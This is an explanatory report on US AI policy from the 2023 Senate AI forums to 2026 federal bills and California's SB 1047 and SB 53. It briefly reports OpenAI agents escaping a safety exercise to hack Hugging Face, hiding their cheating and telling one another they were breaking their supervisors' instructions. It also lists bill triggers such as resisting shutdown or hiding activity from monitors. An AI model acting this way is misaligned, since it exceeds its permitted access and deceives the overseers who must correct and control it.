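The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, covered risk, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and "doomsday scenarios". The 17 guests included Bengio and Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, the AI investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI. Others came from a union institute, a robotics company and research groups that study AI's effects on society. Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any of it, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats. A much larger audience had come to see Musk and Zuckerberg.

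Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, recalled that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. He then gave each guest 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity, and their "p(hope)". The answers varied wildly, and one participant told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal".

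Bourgon put the probability of doom in the double digits. Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that people would decide the outcome and that it wasn't something to forecast like the weather. He also noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology think tank, compared the risk to the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole.

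The written statements differ most on whether developers should have to prove that a model is safe. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, wanted them to do so before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Since nobody could yet define "safe" precisely, he proposed starting with behavior everyone could agree was unacceptable, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers or revealing classified information. A system that did any of these would come off the market. Every downloaded copy of an open-source model would therefore need to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. This requirement would be very hard to enforce against anyone able to edit the software.

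Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, went further and asked for proof of safety before developers fully trained such a model. He thought making the government find the dangers would be a mistake, because companies would then have less reason to invest in safety research. He also wanted the government to be able to stop development and to hold an off-switch.

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, took the bleakest view, writing that human extinction was the most likely result of building AI smarter than people before solving alignment, and that solving it might take generations. He proposed a licensing office, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would commit not to build such AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. This amounts to a pause, so the senators had a written proposal for one in 2023.

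In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) offered Anthropic's safety policy as a prototype for regulation. The policy sets stricter safety and security standards as models become more dangerous, and it requires Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models improve faster than it can meet those standards. Anthropic would decide for itself when to pause, at least until a regulator adopted the idea. Kaplan said existing systems posed no imminent concern.

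Ng and Casado opposed this whole approach. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying models alone. He compared rules based on training compute to regulating electric motors by horsepower. He also estimated the risk of extinction from an AI takeover by multiplying the chances of three steps: less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 that other AI systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that it would gain the means. The result was 1 in 10 million over a century.

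Ng called the calculation hypothetical, and its result depends almost entirely on numbers he chose. The steps may also be connected. If the leading systems come from similar training methods, the ones meant to catch a rogue system could share its flaw, which would make the second step much more likely once the first had happened. Ng based his first number partly on the claim that advanced AI already knew people wanted it to obey the law. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face less than three years later, which counts against that claim, although hacking a company is far less serious than causing human extinction.

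Casado (2023), in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, treated "doomerism" as a danger in itself. He warned that calls for restraint and licensing would help large companies shut out startups and cause the United States to lose its lead over China. He also wrote, falsely, that the industry had "solved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. In a statement for the same forum, Kaplan described understanding what happens inside these models as a very difficult problem on which Anthropic had made some progress.

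Another group thought the forum had the wrong subject. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, argued that doomsday scenarios were impossible to prove or disprove and should not distract Congress from biased medical software or wrongful arrests. But on testing, she was closer to Russell than to Ng. She wanted mandatory testing and a right to refuse to use AI that failed it, and pointed out that these would also help against future dangers.

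Schumer ended the meeting by listing what he thought everyone could agree on, including that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against both short-term and long-term risks (Schumer, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). Afterwards he told reporters that some of the guests were less alarmed than he had expected (Axios, *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023), and he seems to have left reassured.

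### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

Schumer and his three colleagues, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. Its clearest demand was that Congress spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense "as soon as possible", a target the senators took from an earlier national commission. They asked for emergency funding to close the gap in the meantime. Roll Call (2024) reported that Schumer said defense might get a similar amount.

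The roadmap's section on supporting innovation fills about four pages, and its section on safeguarding against risks fills less than two. In the risk section, the senators encouraged companies to test their models and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards", but they proposed no enforcement. They asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what models can do and to work out when the law should require testing before release. The roadmap has no licensing plan, although Romney's group had sent the four senators one a month earlier.

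AGI appears in the section on national security. The senators noted that experts disagreed about what AGI was, and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. They also asked committees to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an enemy's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons secrets. This idea takes up only one bullet point, though it is more drastic than anything in Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing plan.

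In December, Schumer had said that Congress must create and enforce guardrails. By May, he and his colleagues were encouraging companies to behave well and committees to think about rules. One reason is that the roadmap included only points of consensus. At the forum on innovation, everyone had agreed that the government should spend more on research, which required no sacrifice from anyone in the room. The official summary of the doomsday forum records that the guests disagreed substantially about how worried to be and mostly agreed on more research. A process that keeps only what everyone accepts will favor spending over limits on companies, even if nobody running it intends this.

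Rounds was also vague because he expected committees to resist bills with someone else's name on them. He said in December that the group had "five or six" bills in mind, but he would not name them, and he told senators to "forget about the pride of ownership". A bill that companies oppose needs a senator willing to put their name on it and fight for it, though his advice may be good for passing a bill with broad support.

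### The shadow report and the organizers' defense

The software industry welcomed the roadmap, but reactions from civil society groups were "almost uniformly negative", according to Tech Policy Press. On May 20, 2024, the privacy group EPIC and 52 other organizations and advocates published a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (EPIC, 2024). Its signatories argued that a process that began with "industry in the driver's seat" was bound to fail the public (Axios, 2024). They wanted Congress to start from a decade of research on the harm AI was already doing.

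Accountable Tech, one of the groups behind the shadow report, called the year of closed forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry" and accused companies of delaying legislation. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, objected that the $32 billion could further entrench the largest companies. They were concerned about present harms and wanted companies to show that products were safe before releasing them. Bengio and Russell had asked for the same thing because they worried about extinction, but the senators did not adopt the requirement.

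Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, supported many of the shadow report's goals but considered the roadmap an important step toward bipartisan agreement, with key questions left open.

Schumer defended the roadmap as balancing innovation and risk reduction. He had warned in December that Congress would not manage to legislate in every area. The working group presented the document as a starting point for committees, and Young could point to agreement between the parties. Young said he had expected more of a fight over the role of government and was "frankly a little surprised" by the lack of one (Fortune, 2023). This is a fair defense of a discussion series, but it doesn't explain why Schumer, who could have brought a bill to the floor as majority leader, chose to produce a list of suggestions.

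### The House task force and its report

In February 2024, Speaker Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries appointed 12 members from each party to a House task force on AI. The co-chairs were Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later proposed overriding state AI laws, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Both have degrees in computer science or a related field, which is rare in Congress. The task force published its report on December 17, 2024. The report runs more than 250 pages and contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations.

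The members worked from a list of principles that included "promote AI innovation" and "take an incremental approach", as well as protecting people against risks and harms. They preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, so the agency that approves medical devices would also deal with AI in those devices. This approach, which is close to Ng's position, works well for a product with a defined use, but no existing agency is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release.

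None of the report's 15 chapters is about catastrophic risk or loss of control, though farming, small business and energy each have one. The subject comes up most directly in the chapter on open and closed models, where the members found little evidence at the time for restricting open models. They recommended that the government focus on demonstrable harms, study whether AI made chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse, and keep monitoring the risks. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for most technologies, because Congress can act after the first accidents. Bengio had argued to the Senate a year earlier that this might not work for AI, because the first serious accident could be irreversible.

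The main defense of the incremental approach is that AI changes too fast for a detailed law to stay useful. This is a real problem, especially for a fixed compute threshold like the one in the Romney framework, but it is also a reason to create a regulator that can update its rules, as the licensing proposals would have done.

### Whether the two groups absorbed demands for restraint

The charge that these groups put innovation first is largely correct. The order of the roadmap, its one firm number and the House report's list of chapters all support it. The charge that they absorbed demands for restraint is harder to prove. Scientists asked the Senate for licensing, proof of safety and a conditional halt, and none of these appeared in the roadmap as a proposal. But the senators may simply not have been persuaded, and Ng and Casado gave them arguments against these measures.

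It is also unclear whether the forums delayed a law that would otherwise have passed. Hawley and Blumenthal held public hearings and proposed a specific plan, but they got no law either. Republicans controlled the House throughout, and most Senate bills needed 60 votes. A more modest complaint is that Schumer controlled the Senate floor until January 2025 and spent much of that time on forums and a document. He never held a vote on a bill to limit frontier AI, so no senator had to take a public position on one.

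The forums taught some senators about AI. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected the first one to be a "nothingburger" but had learned a lot. Attendance later fell, so it is unclear how much other senators learned. Judging by attendance, they learned least about catastrophic risk.

Several participants later sponsored or organized work on AI safety. Angus King came to forums on two days in November 2023 and joined Romney's framework the next April. Maggie Hassan attended part of the national security forum and cosponsored the bill that followed the framework. In the House, Don Beyer served on the task force and now helps lead the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Obernolte and Lieu have both since written AI bills. These members may have signed up because they already cared about the subject, so it is hard to credit the meetings with persuading them. The four senators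 who hosted the forums had the most exposure to the experts, and none of them cosponsored Romney's bill. Hawley, who became the best-known Republican champion, boycotted the first forum and had published his licensing framework five days before it.

Few of the recommendations became law. Many could not, because they asked a committee to explore or consider something. The roadmap names six pending Senate bills with approval, on research computing, prize competitions, small business loans, job statistics and similar subjects, but none became law before that Congress ended. Congress also provided far less than $32 billion for civilian AI in the following budget year. The clearest success is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The senators had asked for action on such images, but Ted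 Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the bill.

The annual defense law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. By the November 2026 elections, no recommendation from Schumer's group or the House task force had led to a legal limit on frontier developers.

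## The 2026 bills in Congress, from an off switch to a ban on superintelligence

In 2026 members of Congress proposed the binding limits that Schumer's group and the House task force had avoided. The four most important proposals, from weakest to strongest, would make companies keep an off switch, subject them to outside inspection, let the government block a release, and ban superintelligence. Any that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse.

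| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger developers | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Superintelligence, systems with "precursor" abilities, and other advanced AI |
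| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal government, with its exact powers under negotiation | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Heaviest sanction | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison | Blocked release | Up to 20 years in prison |
| State AI laws | No override | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides them | No override reported |
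| Sponsors | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Thune, Cruz (R); Klobuchar (D) | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) |
| Latest status | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026; pending in House committees | No published text by mid-September 2026 | Unveiled September 23, 2026, without a bill number |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order them to take these steps, but only after finding that a "covered incident" had already happened. Such incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding what it is doing from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended, as well as unintended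 conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

Lieu argued that the government had no proper tool for such an emergency. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used an export control directive to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline, because it thought their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu pointed out that the directive gave officials no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would let them slow a system down or disable one of its capabilities.

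In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's House office also presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face hack. But the hack may not count as a covered incident, because the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke out during a safety exercise. The government could reply that testing ends once the agents are on another company's servers. That seems the better reading, but a company facing $20 million a day would certainly dispute it. The bill's drafting date is July 13, so the exclusion may predate the news of the hack.

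The bill also applies only to companies that make their technology available to others, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 was 269 pages long and covered topics from AI literacy to international standards. In July they introduced its frontier AI rules as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from SB 53.

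Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private inspector licensed by the department. The inspector could examine the company's records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

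The secretary could then halt the model's release, its use inside the company or its development. The 2024 bill from Romney's group covered only release. An emergency order would start as provisional and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would probably make a repeat of the June directive against Anthropic unlawful. It would protect companies from improvised shutdowns, but it would leave all the emergency power with one cabinet member, whom the president can fire.

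Two other provisions look weak. Inspectors would judge whether a company had reduced risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A sufficiently useful model could pass despite a serious chance of causing mass death, and the bill gives no method for weighing benefits such as medical discoveries against that risk. The department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

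Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" (Obernolte's House office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He supported the bill because he thought it could pass.

### The Senate draft

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when they design their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan, citing a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks, wrote that the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

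The draft ranks above the FRONTIER Act here because it would let the government act before a danger was imminent. That ranking could change, since setting the bar for "unsafe" too high would make this power useless, and the FRONTIER Act's orders can apply to a model that nobody plans to release. Cruz scheduled a committee session on the draft before the August recess but then canceled it, saying he wanted to work on child safety first.

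### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Also on September 3, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents. Common Dreams contrasted the two bills.

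*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Either condition is enough, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill requires a system to meet all three of its conditions.

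A separate ban would cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

OpenAI's Astra, released on September 3, is a good test of these definitions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it could qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra matches people at most mental work and is already superintelligence under the sponsors' wording. News reports described the ban as covering systems that exceed human ability, which would leave more room to argue that Astra is exempt. The difference between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether OpenAI had to withdraw its main product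 for good. The second condition would not cover Astra, because there is no public evidence that it could disempower humanity.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but its list of precursor abilities includes deception and, read literally, would probably ban many of the general-purpose models now on sale. Almost any good chatbot can write a convincing lie. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and a newer model from the same company can probably still deceive. The new department would have to decide how capable of deception a model must be before the ban applies.

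Development of advanced AI outside the bans would stop until the Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had written safety rules. After that, a company would submit a plan before developing a model and would need final approval before releasing it to the public. Bengio wanted a stronger requirement, proof of safety before full training. The department could also monitor systems throughout their life, order companies to remove dangerous capabilities and destroy any superintelligence, MeriTalk reported.

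The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the law could staff the department quickly and have it write weak rules, while one who wanted a long pause could move slowly. Sanders had already tried a similar approach in March 2026, when he introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

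Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the ban, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw the bill as a priority for Democrats who might run for president in 2028.

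### Pausing without an international agreement

The most common objection to the pause is that it would stop only American companies. People who raise this objection assume that Chinese developers would carry on, could catch up before the pause ended, and would leave the world worse off if they reached superintelligence first. Trump holds the last of these views strongly, and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

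Some heads of AI companies say they would accept a pause if others joined. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support one if other countries and companies also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Both could be sincere and still never have to stop, because the condition isn't met until others act.

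Casar acknowledged the objection when he presented the bill, and replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address competition from China. American airlines must follow safety rules whatever their Chinese competitors do, but the benefit of an AI pause depends on what competitors do.

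The bill offers a better answer by requiring the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes the aim as preventing its development anywhere in the world. But the pause would not wait for an agreement, so the United States would negotiate after giving up part of what it had to offer. Still, the United States would be more believable in asking other countries to stop if it had already stopped itself.

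Sanders instead replied that if company leaders admit they are losing control of their products, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced ones. On this view, winning the race doesn't help, because an uncontrollable American system is as dangerous as a Chinese one. The objection is also weaker if Trump is right that the United States leads China "by a lot". With a large lead, the country could pause briefly and stay ahead, though the lead wouldn't justify an indefinite pause.

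In December 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate halt to advanced model development and data center construction, and for a stop to chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Cutting off chips would weaken the assumption that Chinese companies could catch up quickly, but it might also make China less willing to sign a treaty. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to start with a smaller step, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

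The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had supported the Kill Switch Act, did not endorse the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs it, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not say which parts went too far. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, so he clearly thinks the race is dangerous. He may want the deal before the pause. His response should still worry the sponsors, because a broader coalition would have to begin with groups like his.

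### Why safety rules come with limits on the states

The Kill Switch Act and the reported terms of the superintelligence ban leave state AI laws alone, but the two proposals with the most support from Republican leaders and negotiators would limit them. The reason goes back to a failed attempt to limit the states without offering anything in return. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Another attempt late in the year also failed. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so companies that wanted a lasting override still needed Congress.

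The vote showed that preemption could not pass on its own. Companies would have good reason to fight a safety law without preemption, because they would have to obey it on top of the state laws. The obvious trade is to give supporters of safety rules a federal law in exchange for a single standard for the industry. Obernolte and Trahan argued for this trade in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* and promised that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

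Trahan's own office said the three-year override in the June draft would have covered a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Steinhauser thought the draft's safety rules did not justify overriding that law, according to Mollenkamp.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower, overriding state rules only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. But the bill has no three-year limit, so the override would be permanent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's House office lists the targeted laws as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. These are the main laws that champions in the states have passed.

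As written, the bill could also suspend California's requirements months before the federal ones applied, because companies would have a year after enactment to publish their federal safety plans, while the override has no such delay. The bill forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new" obligations. Trahan's summary makes clear that she means existing laws as well, but a state could ask a court to read "new" as excluding them.

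Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what Congress offers. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed inspectors and emergency orders, neither of which SB 53 has. In exchange, California could no longer tighten its rules after an accident. Losing that power matters more if federal officials are reluctant to act, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules.

After the election Democrats had less need to accept such terms from Republican negotiators, at least in committee. Trahan plans new legislation on independent testing and companies' liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. An analyst quoted there suggested that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, which are harder for a president to veto. They would still need Republican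 votes in the Senate, and those Republicans are likely to ask for preemption in return.

### The proposed select committee on AI

Several committees have jurisdiction over AI. The Senate Commerce Committee has S. 2938 and would also handle Cruz's draft. In the House, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. A select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject, could combine their work.

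Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI on September 29, 2026, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The idea then became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Schumer. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men on November 19 to ask for their plans. In the letter, published by Hickenlooper's Senate office (2026), he suggested a select committee and asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that contributes substantially to building its own more capable successors.

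Van Hollen responded within days by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate and mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* supports a joint panel as the way to deal with the danger of automated AI research. The two chambers can create one without the president's signature, which makes it easier to get than any of the bills.

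Existing committees have reason to resist a select committee, which could take their bills, witnesses and some of their publicity. The Commerce Committee has the most to lose in the Senate. In the House, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who wants to chair the Science Committee, already has plans for AI legislation. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both seem to have expected resistance from the chairs. Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee would "complement" the others, and Van Hollen promised that existing committees would keep their oversight of the industry.

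Such promises could also weaken the panel. Hickenlooper wanted it to have "power and resources" but did not say whether it could send bills to the floor. Without that authority, it could hold hearings and write recommendations, much as Schumer's forums did. Senate Democrats were still debating how to regulate AI quickly when the Associated Press published *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) on November 20, and the committee was still a proposal in early December.

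## Scott Wiener's path from SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 53 is one of the state laws that the FRONTIER Act would partly override. Newsom considered Wiener's two bills a year apart, so comparing them gives a fairly clear idea of what he was willing to sign.

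### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature sent to Newsom covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data) if the extra computing cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

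Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. The developer would also have to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled. The central rule, which applied later, would bar the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer would judge that risk itself and would not need a license, but the attorney general could challenge its judgment in court.

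Each developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

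The bill protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have to identify their customers and be able to cut them off. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve new definitions of a covered model.

### What Wiener gave up before the final vote

In August 2024, Wiener made his largest concessions on SB 1047, many of which Anthropic had requested. The company had written in July that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe but let them choose their own safety methods beforehand.

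The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed enforcement agency, and the perjury charges for false safety certifications. It no longer let the attorney general seek large fines from developers before any harm or imminent threat. It required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American injury law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

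Startups and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, also got concessions. The $10 million threshold kept cheap fine-tuning from turning a small company into a regulated developer. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have to recall software already on other people's computers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. This was not an endorsement, but no other leading developer that had opposed the bill came as close to one.

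### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should set the rules and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected especially to its effect on open models. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

Wiener also faced opposition from senior members of his own party. Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill and called its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, separately called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Such opposition from Washington to a state bill was unusual, and it made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill. Some of the opponents wanted some regulation. Two of the eight,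 Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, now support federal action on AI, and both said in 2026 that they did not regret opposing SB 1047.

The bill's supporters were a less obvious alliance. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU and more than 100 people in film and television who signed an open letter. Elon Musk supported it too, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill and issued a joint statement after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). But scientists were divided. Andrew Ng opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher whom Newsom would soon ask for advice.

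### The votes and the disputed polls

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Overriding a veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate, which the bill had, and 54 in the Assembly, where it was six short. California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

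Polls gave opposite results depending on how they described the bill. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. In its two August polls, 65% and 70% supported the bill. CalChamber's poll described a new agency, orders from state bureaucrats, and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and it mentioned the risk that companies would leave the state. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

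CalChamber's wording was the more misleading of the two, because a small startup would rarely spend $100 million on training a model. But the institute's question left out the arguments against the bill. After the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) treated public opinion as settled. The polls suggest that people like safety testing when someone describes it to them, but they are poor evidence that many voters knew about SB 1047 or would have punished a legislator for opposing it.

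### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the argument that only Congress should act, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so strict rules could apply to a large model doing something basic. He wrote that any law should rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

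Wiener replied that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He had a point, since a bill that also covered small models would have alarmed the startups that Newsom wanted to protect. The bill also allowed for change, because a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027.

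The complaint about size also fits badly with Newsom's later signing of SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. A small but dangerous model can escape that law as easily as it could have escaped SB 1047. Newsom may have found a rough threshold acceptable once the duties attached to it were lighter, but he doesn't say so in the message.

### Open models and liability

Developers of open models had a stronger case. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the model's safeguards, and the company cannot take the copies back. SB 1047 still required the company to take reasonable care before release to prevent the model and certain modified versions from causing critical harm. Wiener could cite the limit on shutdowns and the rule that made anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning responsible for the result, but these changes did not help a company that feared being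 sued over a stranger's cheap modification.

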